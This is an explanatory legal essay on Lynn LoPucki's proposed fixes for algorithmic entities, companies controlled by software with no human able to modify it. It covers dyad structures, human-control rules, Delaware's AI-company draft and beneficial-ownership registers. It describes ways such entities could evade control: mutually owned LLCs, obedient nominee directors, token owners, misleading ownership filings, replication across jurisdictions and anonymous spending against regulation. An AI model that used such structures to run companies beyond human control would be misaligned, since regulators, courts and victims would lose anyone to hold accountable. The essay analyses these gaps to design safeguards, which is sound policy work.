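# Lynn LoPucki's proposed legal fixes for algorithmic entities and AI-controlled companies

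## What algorithmic entities are and the four legal changes LoPucki says are needed

Lynn LoPucki is an American law professor who taught at the UCLA School of Law when he took up this subject. In *Algorithmic Entities*, published in the Washington University Law Review, LoPucki (2018) argued that existing law lets a computer program run a company with no human in charge, and that this greatly increases the danger from artificial intelligence.

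A legal entity is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and bring or defend a lawsuit. Human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies are all legal entities. A computer program, however capable, is not. The law treats it as property, so it cannot on its own open a bank account, lease an office or sue a customer who fails to pay.

Governments create corporations and similar entities by granting them charters, which usually takes little more than a short filing and a fee. The most important type here is the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US business form. Its owners, called "members", write most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. That agreement may make rights and duties depend on a program's output. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are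 Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that some businesses already pay their owners by software formulas that no human follows in detail.

### The definition

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" (AE) for a legal entity controlled by an algorithm. The algorithm must make the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program but must no longer be able to modify it. A trading firm whose owner leaves every decision to software but keeps the power to rewrite it is therefore not an AE. It becomes one when the owner gives up that power. LoPucki calls the person who sets up an AE and then gives up control its "initiator".

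Under LoPucki's definition, an entity can hire employees, lawyers and even human directors and still be an AE, provided that they act on the algorithm's instructions and have neither the right nor the ability to control it. A nonprofit corporation with no members falls outside the definition because, although nobody owns it, a human board makes its decisions.

Such a business can be simple. Bayern's example was a network of Bitcoin vending machines in which software pays people to install or restock the machines after verifying that the work is done. LoPucki thought a computer costing a few hundred dollars could run a business like that, perhaps for years, until circumstances changed in a way the program could not handle. He listed several reasons why someone might launch an AE, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and avoiding criminal liability. An initiator who tells a program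 to maximise financial return and then surrenders control may escape conviction for the crimes the program goes on to direct, because prosecutors may be unable to prove intent.

### Bayern's construction and whether it is lawful

Bayern (2014) introduced the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. In his original version, a founder creates an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to follow an autonomous system, transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company, and resigns as its only member. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for more than twenty states' LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days, or any other period the operating agreement provides. Bayern argued that these are default rules, which a founder can override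 in advance in the operating agreement.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, disagreed, first in a series of blog posts and then at length in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that an LLC cannot continue to exist without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". On Scherer's reading, a company with no members left stops being an LLC, and the statutory grace periods are only temporary.

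LoPucki thought Bayern's claim about memberless companies "questionable" too. He built instead on a fallback that Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, had put in a footnote:

1. A person forms two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that place each company under the control of an autonomous system.
2. The person makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
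3. The person withdraws from both.

Two companies remain, each with one member, and LoPucki calls the pair a "dyad". LLC statutes require a member, but their definition of who can be one includes other companies, so the 90-day period never starts. He concluded that AEs are probably possible under the LLC statutes of all, or nearly all, US jurisdictions.

LoPucki went further than Bayern, who had assumed that corporations were safe from algorithmic control because their boards must consist of natural persons. Delaware lets a corporation's founding certificate provide otherwise. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gave management to an LLC instead of a board. Delaware granted the charter, but this does not show how a court would treat such a company once the human behind it was gone.

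Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answered Scherer in detail. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for periods without members. Virginia's statute lets an LLC form without members and sets no default deadline for adding one. The 90-day rule is not among the dissolution rules that the uniform act bars founders from changing. A dissolved company also continues to exist during its winding-up, which can last for years, and can still go to court during that time.

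Bayern also responded to what he saw as the feeling behind Scherer's objection, that judges would find the whole thing absurd. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Would the seller get the house back and keep the money as well? What claim would the neighbours bring? If a court did insist on human members, a founder could choose members who would be unable to exercise control in practice. Bayern imagined 1,000 scattered strangers, a rule that 990 must agree to any change, and a small payment to twenty of them to vote no every time. Any of these arrangements would need only one permissive state, since other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the state where it was formed.

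Bayern and LoPucki have the stronger argument about the dyad, in which two companies own only each other. Scherer's objection depends on a company having no member, but each company in a dyad has one. Bayern even reads him as conceding that the practical workarounds would succeed. A judge might still look through the arrangement, though, and Bayern allowed that some questions will stay open until people see these structures in use. LoPucki (2018) soon made the point less cautiously in *Algorithmic entities*, an April 2018 column for the Daily Journal that described a "consensus among legal scholars" that anyone with the means can put an algorithm in control of a company without breaking any law. "Consensus" was too strong, since Scherer had publicly disagreed with Bayern, but others have since taken Bayern's side. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, for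 example, treats zero-member LLCs as something the legal framework already allows.

### What removing the human adds

Bayern and LoPucki agree on most of the law but disagree about whether it matters. LoPucki accepts that AEs are lawful, and he closes by saying that "the survival of the human race" may depend on the fact that entity law governs far more than a company's internal affairs. In 2019 Bayern quoted that remark as a sign of LoPucki's horror at Bayern's premises, which is not quite what LoPucki wrote.

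Bayern thought AEs have few drawbacks, because an autonomous system with "a single willing collaborator" can already do nearly everything a company can do. The people who run a firm may give its software as much control as they like, and if they give it full control, an outsider could not tell the firm from an AE. In his later book *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern made light of the fear of a hostile AI, doubting that it would conquer humanity by buying houses. He has modest uses in mind, such as a charity that awards grants on fixed criteria no employee can bend, or a publisher's licensing broker whose independence authors can rely on.

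LoPucki gave three reasons for thinking AEs more dangerous than algorithms with human collaborators.

First, an AE can be more ruthless than a human controller. It has no sympathy unless someone programs it in, whereas almost any human, however lax, would refuse to go past some point. Second, an AE is harder to deter. A government can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure too, but an AE that plans a bombing risks only the money it spends on the plan. Third, an AE is easier to replicate. Copying a program and forming another company takes very little time (Delaware sold one-hour incorporation for $1,000 when LoPucki wrote). A human-controlled business that wants copies of itself must either recruit and trust new people or leave one person in charge of all the copies, which gives a court grounds to stop treating them as separate companies.

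LoPucki illustrated replication with ten jurisdictions, each 90 per cent likely to ban AEs. An AE with a copy in each would have one surviving copy on average, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The true odds could be well below that because legislatures imitate one another, but even nine bans may achieve very little if a copy survives in the tenth jurisdiction.

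Ruthlessness is the weakest of LoPucki's replies, because Bayern compares the AE with a human who has ceded all control, and a human who isn't watching the program won't stop it either. Deterrence is a much stronger reply. Even an idle owner who keeps the power to change the operating agreement can be ordered by a court to use it. Bayern supplies the best evidence for this. He wrote that the arrangement is "fragile" when a founder stays on as sole member, because the founder can rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits, so the software gains "no new meaningful freedom". If that is right, removing the founder does give the software something new. Bayern would answer that owners can give up their power by contract, but a company whose owners have all done so is already very close to an AE, however many members it has on paper. A useful law would therefore distinguish people who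 can stop the program from people who cannot, which a rule that merely requires a human name does not do.

### The four changes

Bayern once said that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked his technique. LoPucki replied that Bayern never said what the amendment would contain or how it would work. By 2019 Bayern had written in one piece that legislatures could repeal the relevant statutes if they had the will, but in another that prevention would take "a fundamental overhaul of business law".

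LoPucki's own list comes near the end of his article. He wrote that "essentially four changes in the law" would be necessary to prevent AEs or to control them if they existed:

1. Direct regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The law would mandate certain programming features and verify their installation.
2. A prohibition on algorithmic control of entities.
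3. A duty on all entities to reveal their beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control them.
4. Automated international cooperation that can trace money in real time, which would require changes to treaties.

LoPucki thought any solution must meet these conditions. He drafted no statute for any of them, and he doubted that governments would make the changes in time.

### Regulating the AI itself

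Direct regulation of AGI is the least developed item on the list. LoPucki names no programming feature that the law should mandate. His footnotes cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who recommended programming restrictions backed by mathematical proof, and Scherer, LoPucki's opponent on the LLC question, who proposed an agency to certify the safety of AI systems. LoPucki's definition suggests one candidate, although he never proposes it. If an entity is algorithmic only when no human can modify its program, a feature that always left some accountable person able to modify or stop the program would keep AEs from forming.

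LoPucki expected resistance to limits on programming because they could slow innovation and weaken weapons under algorithmic control, shifting the balance of military power. He thought limits were the safer course for humanity as a whole, but that this was "hardly a sufficient condition to produce legislation". He also argued that if profitable AEs exist by the time legislators take up the question, they would probably share the constitutional right to spend money to influence elections, which the US Supreme Court recognized for corporations in *Citizens United* (2010). They could use that right anonymously to oppose their own regulation.

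The American frontier-AI laws of 2025 and 2026 take a different approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such state requirement (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

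The audits come closest to the verification LoPucki wanted. But the developers write their own safety frameworks, and none of the three laws requires a model to contain any particular feature, let alone one related to who controls a company. The laws also apply to the firms that build the largest models, while an initiator, as LoPucki pointed out, needs only a copy of the software and a programmer to change its objectives. His own proposal has a similar gap, because a law confined to AGI would not cover the vending-machine program, which is nowhere near AGI. Only a rule about who may control a company would cover it.

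## Requiring every company to have a human in control

Requiring a human in control of every company is the second of LoPucki's four changes, and he gives it two sentences. He writes that algorithmic control of entities "would have to be prohibited" because algorithms could otherwise commit crimes for which no human is responsible, and could resist regulation by asserting the rights of the companies they control. Like Bayern, he offers no wording for the rule.

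The wording of the requirement matters because several rules that sound adequate are not. The four candidates below are ordered from easiest to hardest to draft. The test for each is whether it would break up a dyad, a pair of LLCs that own only each other, and what a determined initiator could do next. Neither Bayern nor LoPucki proposed these rules as a set or tested them this way, although most of the evidence is LoPucki's.

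### Every company must have a member

This rule is already common outside the United States. LoPucki examined eight foreign jurisdictions, which he chose for their variety, and found that all eight required a company to have an owner from the moment it is formed.

An American version would outlaw the zero-member LLC, which would settle the argument between Bayern and Scherer. If it covered shareholders too, it would prohibit another of LoPucki's designs, in which two Delaware corporations manage each other and the parent never issues shares. It would still allow the dyad, because each of the dyad's companies has a member.

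A legislature could require the member to be human, but that would be unworkable because it would outlaw ordinary subsidiaries, which are companies owned by other companies.

### Circular ownership is void

British law forbids a company to hold shares in its own parent and voids any issue of such shares. Switzerland also bars circular ownership. In a dyad, each company is the other's parent, so such a rule would cancel both holdings and leave both companies without members.

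The ban on circular ownership works best alongside a rule that every company must have an owner. A chain of owners that cannot loop back on itself has to end somewhere, usually with a human. But it could also end with a nonprofit corporation that has no members, or with an ownerless entity from another country. LoPucki also describes a loop that runs through several countries, some of which do not record who owns a company, so no government could see all of it.

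An initiator could get around the requirement more simply, because ownership and management are separate. Two companies can manage each other by contract without owning each other. The initiator could then admit a stranger as a member of each, with a small share of the profits and no say in management. Both companies would have a human owner but no human in control.

### At least one director must be human

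Delaware has no such rule for corporations, which is why LoPucki could form BA 230 Corporation without a board. Delaware's annual tax report is supposed to list at least one director, but LoPucki filed the 2016 report online without naming any. The state took his payment, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing.

Other countries are stricter. The table shows the most permissive of the common company types LoPucki found in each of the eight jurisdictions he examined, based on the law when he wrote.

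| Jurisdiction and company type | Circular ownership barred? | Humans required |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weakly | None |
| United Kingdom company | Yes | One director |
| China LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| Germany GmbH | No | One director |
| Japan LLC | No | One representative |
| India LLP | No | Two designated partners |
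| Switzerland LLC | Yes | One managing director |

LoPucki counts five of the eight as requiring corporate owners to appoint humans to act for them. He leaves out the United Kingdom, where an initiator could appoint two companies as extra directors to outvote the human director. Of the five, he thinks only Switzerland and China expect the human to exercise independent judgement. India's designated partners file documents and are liable for penalties, duties that LoPucki calls "all ministerial".

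The bigger weakness is the market in nominee directors, people who hold a directorship in name and do as they are told. LoPucki cites a 2012 Guardian investigation that found two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies, far more than anyone could actually direct. Under a typical contract, the nominee acts only on written instructions and resigns on request, and some nominees sign a power of attorney. Nominees usually follow even improper orders because the owner can dismiss them at any time. This obedience is unlawful almost everywhere, since directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but LoPucki found it "common and effective".

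A human director would still give prosecutors someone to question and courts someone to fine. LoPucki noted that a nominee shareholder might disobey the algorithm or expose it, and a nominee director could do the same. But a dyad could meet the rule by hiring two compliant directors, and the algorithm would still control the company.

### A human must hold real control

The remaining option is a rule based on actual power rather than title. It might require every company to have, at all times, at least one identified natural person with both the legal right and the practical ability to overrule, replace or stop its software and to wind the company up. No operating agreement could waive those powers or set a voting threshold that prevents their use.

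This test rules out a dyad, a company whose only human owner is a stranger with a share of the profits, and Bayern's company of 1,000 scattered strangers.

Some of the legal rules this requirement would need already exist, and LoPucki mentions several of them in his footnotes for other purposes. British law recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the real directors usually follow. A drafter would have to extend that definition to cover programs, which are not people. Swiss law gives managing directors a duty of overall management that they cannot give up. In Germany, shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let a disqualified person manage the company are liable to it for the damage. A similar provision could make initiators liable for the damage if they abandon the company.

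Three problems remain. A nominee can swear to powers he does not have, so the rule depends on identity checks and some way to test the claim. An initiator can form the company in a jurisdiction with laxer laws. And a person who could stop the software may never check what it is doing.

A human controller who does nothing is the least serious of these problems, since a court can still order that person to act. Requiring a human to approve every decision would be much harder to enforce, and it would also apply to many firms with good reasons to automate. Requiring a human to have the power to stop and replace the software is a more sensible minimum.

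### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents run companies openly. In June 2026 a state committee on AI proposed a bill to test such companies, Spotlight Delaware reported. The bill's public advocates are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, a firm that encodes law into AI systems and leads the state's partnership with industry on the project. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued that a ban would fail and that the activity would move offshore. They also said that legal form gives the law "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

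The Delaware General Assembly's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which has one member and one manager. The manager must be an AI agent, meaning software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent runs the business and must document each action in a signed record. The member must put in enough cash to keep the company adequately capitalised, and add more when necessary. The Secretary of State would set the minimum amount.

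AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with exemptions from some state rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide who may take part. Each test could last up to 24 months. An AIC could deal only with other entities, not with individual consumers, and would have to tell them that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it. The Secretary of State could suspend a test and order the company dissolved.

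Much of this comes close to a real-control rule. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC cannot own another, so two of them could not form a dyad. The member can change the agent's abilities and training, see every record and dissolve the company. Each applicant must also swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent.

The two chapters do not ensure that a human holds those powers. The company chapter allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The sandbox chapter accepts applications only from entities, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals, so an AIC's sole member would never be a human during the trial. No clause requires a human to control that member. Two ordinary LLCs could own each other, follow an algorithm and apply for one of them to become the member of an AIC. The member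 must name an individual as its representative, but that person needs no power over the agent and could be a nominee.

So the draft does not guarantee an accountable human. The committee might well reject a dyad, since the application asks about the legal history of the applicant's key personnel and officials can demand more information. But that protection depends on the committee's judgement and would last only as long as the sandbox. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well. Without the committee, that law would need a clause about who controls the member.

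The draft also limits the member's liability. The member does not owe the AIC's debts. If the company was adequately capitalised at the time, the member also avoids liability based solely on the law of agency, which normally makes people liable for what others do on their behalf. The protection ends if the member uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

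LoPucki worries that prosecutors could not prove an initiator's intent. One clause in the draft addresses intent by presuming that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This would help someone suing the AIC, but it attributes the intent to the software, which cannot be imprisoned. If the harm exceeds the company's assets and none of the exceptions applies, the victims bear the remaining loss.

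The people behind the bill give different accounts of its liability shield. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for companies to take part. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as saying, "We're not trying to shield liability." The bill's text fits Zeberkiewicz's account better. WHYY also quoted Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, who sees "no overarching regulatory plan" for the consequences. Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware replied that it would be irresponsible for the leading state for company formation to ignore the subject.

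Outsiders would struggle to judge the trial because applications and reports to the sandbox committee would be exempt from public-records requests, though officials could share them with regulators and grand juries. The filing that names an AIC's member would be public.

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described the bill on 19 November as a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly. WHYY expected lawmakers to consider it in January 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October asking for documents.

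Argentina has its own 2026 proposal for non-human companies. Lawmakers there, like those in Delaware, should ask whether a court could find a person with the power to switch the software off.

### Personhood bans and California's liability law

Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would block a court or agency from treating a program as a person in its own right, but an AE does not need that status because its company is already a legal person.

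Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, shows how little a personhood ban would change. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna has made decisions there about stock, prices and daily operations since April 2026, and that it hires employees. Luna can do all this without being a legal person. The shop is not an AE if the people behind it can still change or remove Luna, but a personhood ban would not stop them from giving up that power.

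Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, targets companies more directly by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. That would rule out Delaware's AIC, where the AI agent is the manager by law. The ban might not apply to a dyad, because each company's papers could name the other as its manager. For it to apply, "serving" would have to cover software that makes the decisions without holding the post.

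California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with liability instead of control. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An initiator who adapted a program before abandoning it could therefore lose that defence in a civil case. The injured person would still have to find the initiator and prove the rest of the claim, and the law doesn't address criminal intent. AB 316 is also in tension with the Delaware draft, which would protect the owner of an adequately capitalised AIC from some claims over an AI agent's conduct.

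### Human managers or human owners

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, make the strongest demand for human control. *The Rights Monster* (November 2026) calls for a natural person in control of every company. By contrast, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AIs run.

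An AI-run company with human owners is better for creditors than an anonymous program with a digital wallet, because they can sue the company and a capital requirement can ensure that it has some money to pay them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are probably right that businesses will delegate more decisions to software whatever legislatures do. But a lawsuit against a company puts only its assets at risk, so LoPucki's argument about deterrence still applies.

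Whether the two proposals can be reconciled depends on what "control" means. If a person must make or approve the company's decisions, the requirement rules out an A-corp. If a person only needs the power to overrule and dismiss the AI, an A-corp could comply, provided its owners really had that power. Owners who could only collect the profits would have no more control than the stranger whom an initiator admits to a dyad for appearances.

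## Making companies identify the people who control them

The third of LoPucki's four proposed changes would make every entity reveal its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Without this information, a rule that every company must have a human in control would do little good, because officials could not tell which companies break it.

### How disclosure would expose an algorithmic entity

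LoPucki argues that under such a rule, an AE would have to either admit that an algorithm controls it or fraudulently name a human. If it named someone, investigators could question that person and consider whether they plausibly ran the company. He cites *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank and United Nations study of how corrupt officials hide money. Investigators told its researchers that front men usually "give up, confess, and cooperate" when the police come.

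The study distinguished front men from professional service providers, and a nominee who lends his name for a living may take longer to confess. His confession would also help investigators less than usual, because an algorithmic entity's front man may know only an email address and a regular payment, while a money launderer's can name his boss. Even so, the confession would show that the company had filed a false report, giving a court a reason to act against it.

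Existing registers rarely require companies to identify the people who control them. LoPucki found that a Delaware corporation must name an incorporator, who files the founding document, a registered agent, who receives legal papers, and a contact, to whom the agent forwards them. None of these people has to know who owns the company. Lists of shareholders are not much better, because a shareholder may be a company in a second country that belongs to companies in a third. Some businesses also sell ready-made "shelf companies", and when LoPucki wrote, US law did not require the sellers to record who bought them.

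LoPucki's account of what a working system would need comes to four steps:

1. Every entity has a continuing duty to report its beneficial owners, so that later changes reach the register.
2. The government collects identity documents for those owners.
3. It checks the documents against the records of whoever issued them.
4. It assesses whether each supposed owner plausibly owns or controls the entity.

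Checking with the issuer matters because the name on a register may not belong to a real person. *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes how a Florida man and his co-conspirators obtained $24 million in pandemic relief, partly through companies registered to synthetic identities they controlled.

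Judging plausibility is harder. A person can control a company through a loyal relative, through fear, or through a contract with a bank that votes its shares as the person directs. LoPucki adds that privacy laws and national borders would restrict investigators. If officials suspect an AE, though, they could ask the supposed controller to stop the software or change its instructions while they watch. LoPucki does not mention this simpler test.

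The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. LoPucki notes that this definition does not contemplate AEs. *The Puppet Masters* states the assumption behind it, that a legal person "can never be the ultimate controller" because some human always controls it. Officials who share this assumption will probably treat a missing name as a clerical error or a sign of a hidden human, and look for someone who does not exist.

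### Sharman's experiments

LoPucki's evidence that identity checks are weak comes mainly from two experiments involving the political scientist J.C. Sharman. Both tested corporate service providers, the businesses that form companies for clients. International standards require these providers to collect proof of a client's identity.

In the larger experiment, Sharman and his colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous incorporation to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. Almost half of the providers did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22 per cent required no identity documents.

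Sharman had earlier approached 54 providers in 22 countries on behalf of a fictitious consulting business. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 28 wanted notarised or certified proof of identity, and 17 would form a company for anyone with a credit card and a delivery address. LoPucki reports those 17 as 31 per cent, which is their share of all 54 providers. They made up 38 per cent of the providers that gave valid replies.

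Sharman then bought two companies. One, in the Seychelles, had a nominee director and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. Its bank, in Cyprus, required proof of his identity. The other was a Nevada corporation whose formation papers did not name him. One of the five largest US banks opened an online account for it after seeing an ordinary scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

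The larger experiment recorded providers' replies, not how many companies they would have formed, and both experiments predate the reforms of the 2020s. But the Nevada purchase shows that at least some of the offers were real. Stricter providers would not have solved the problem because, as LoPucki points out, an initiator can deal directly with the government that issues the charter, and governments asked for less identification than providers did.

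### The Corporate Transparency Act

In 2018 LoPucki called disclosure "not a presently viable reform". The Corporate Transparency Act of 2017 was then pending in Congress, and he cited an estimate that its 2016 predecessor had a 1 per cent chance of passing. FinCEN traces this line of bills back to 2008. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger law against money laundering.

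The 1 per cent estimate applied only to one bill in one Congress, so it was not a forecast for 2021. LoPucki's own judgement was broader, and for a time it looked too pessimistic. FinCEN's 2022 rule implementing the Act was somewhat stricter than the 2017 bill, which he had called "minimalist".

| Step | 2017 bill | FinCEN's 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing duty to report | Update within 60 days | Update within 30 days |
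| Identity documents | Document number | Document number and image |
| Check against the issuer's records | None | None |
| Assessment of plausibility | None | None |

Companies had to update their reports, but Tax Notes (2023) pointed out that the regulations did not mention filing an update when a company dissolves, so the register could fill with records of the owners of companies that no longer existed.

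Reporting began on 1 January 2024. Companies formed that year had 90 days to file, and older ones had until 1 January 2025. Shortly before that deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and a second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule in January. By 18 February 2025 neither order was in effect, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March for most companies. But on 2 March, before that deadline arrived, the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the Act against US citizens and domestic companies.

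FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) set out the legal basis later that month. The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of entities if it finds that their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful against crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. The Treasury made that finding for every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out any owner who was a US person.

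A final rule made the exemptions permanent on 14 August 2026. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the Treasury had no valid ground for skipping the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect, but those 60 days have since passed.

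Courts have disagreed about whether Congress could require the reports. A federal court in Alabama held the Act unconstitutional in 2024, although National Law Review's *Court Challenge to Corporate Transparency Act Rebuffed* notes that the order covered only the plaintiffs. An appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general then urged the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act, arguing that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states.

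The National Small Business Association wanted a ruling that would stop a future administration from applying the Act to domestic companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its case and one other, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The refusal did not settle whether the Act is valid. The Act therefore remains law, and a later Treasury could restore the reporting duty with a new rule.

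Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon on 27 October to restore the reporting requirement, asking the court to strike down both the interim and the final rule, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), 99.9 per cent of businesses are exempt, and FinCEN is expected to finish deleting the data by February 2027. The states also want the court to make FinCEN keep the database. Unless the court intervenes, an American company has no duty under the Act to tell the federal government who controls it.

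LoPucki was therefore wrong about whether Congress would act, but right to doubt that the United States would soon have working disclosure. His explanation holds up less well. He thought the main opposition came from buyers who wanted anonymity, and that Delaware's culture resisted collecting the information more than any other jurisdiction's. But the Treasury's stated reason for cutting back reporting in 2025 was the burden on small businesses, and Delaware and Nevada are among the states suing to bring reporting back.

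### A dyad fills in the form

Suppose an initiator forms two Delaware LLCs in 2024, and each company's first report names the initiator as its owner. The initiator then turns the pair into a dyad run by an algorithm. Each company now has 30 days to update its report.

The rule defines a beneficial owner as any individual who, directly or indirectly, exercises "substantial control" over the company or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it (Dorsey & Whitney, 2022).

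The ownership test requires a company to look through any entity that owns it until it reaches individuals, as the Small Business Association of Michigan's *Uncle Sam Wants You* explains. Because A's owner is B and B's owner is A, the search never reaches an individual.

The control test covers senior officers, people who can appoint or remove them, and people with substantial influence over important decisions. If the companies have no human officers, nobody meets this test either, because the algorithm that makes the decisions is not an individual.

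A truthful update would therefore name no beneficial owner. 31 CFR 1010.380 requires details of "every individual who is a beneficial owner", and a dyad has none. The regulation provides no way for a company to declare that it has no human controller, and it does not order an investigation when a report names nobody. FinCEN's filing system might reject a blank form as incomplete, but that would not be an inquiry into who runs the company. FinCEN said in its guidance that it expected every reporting company to have at least one beneficial owner, and FATF assumes the same.

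The form would still give investigators one lead, because companies formed in 2024 or later also had to name their "company applicant", the person who filed the formation papers. That person could be the initiator, or an employee of a formation business who knows nothing about the algorithm.

The dyad could also fill in the form truthfully by hiring a human chief executive who obeyed the algorithm. As a senior officer, that person would count as a beneficial owner. The Act excludes nominees, but only those who act on behalf of "another individual", and an algorithm is not an individual. The company could therefore file an accurate report naming someone with no real power, and would not face the choice between confession and fraud that LoPucki describes.

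A token owner could produce an equally misleading report. Suppose a stranger owns 1 per cent of A and 1 per cent of B, and each company owns the other 99 per cent of its partner. If indirect stakes multiply along each chain of ownership, the stranger's share of A is:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01) + (0.99² × 0.01) + … = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1

On this calculation, the stranger ultimately owns 100 per cent of both companies because no other human owns any part of either. The form would list the stranger as the sole owner, even though the stranger might have no vote and receive almost nothing while the companies kept their profits.

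In December 2026, the two Delaware LLCs would file nothing. If they were Cayman Islands LLCs registered to do business in the United States, they would still have to report. But FinCEN lets a foreign company name no owners if all its beneficial owners are US persons. If the pair filed forms naming no owners, those forms would look the same as one that a Cayman company with one American owner could lawfully file.

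When FinCEN exempted domestic companies, it noted that banks must still ask a company for its beneficial owners when it opens an account. That check could catch an AI-controlled company with no human to name, but not one with an obedient chief executive, or one that is paid in cryptocurrency and never opens an account.

A lawmaker could fix the form fairly easily. It should require the company to name a person who has the power to stop its software and replace its managers, or to declare that no such person exists. That declaration should automatically start an investigation. Officials would still need to check the answers.

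### Registers in Britain, the European Union and New York

The United States was late to this kind of register. In 2022, FinCEN counted at least 30 countries with a central register, and more than 100 had promised reforms.

The United Kingdom has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. On 18 November 2025, the registrar began requiring directors and these controllers to verify their identities under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, with a transition period for those already registered. Verification makes it harder to register an invented person, or a real one who knows nothing about the company. It does not show whether the person controls the company, so a willing nominee can pass.

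A British company can also formally state that it has no registrable controller. An algorithmic company could say this truthfully without arousing suspicion, because ordinary companies may say it too. A company with five equal shareholders, for example, may have no registrable controller, since each owns only 20 per cent and the register's threshold is more than 25 per cent.

In 2015 the European Union required its members to collect beneficial-ownership information, and in 2018 it opened the registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy and personal data. Authorities kept their access, and a 2024 directive also gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering.

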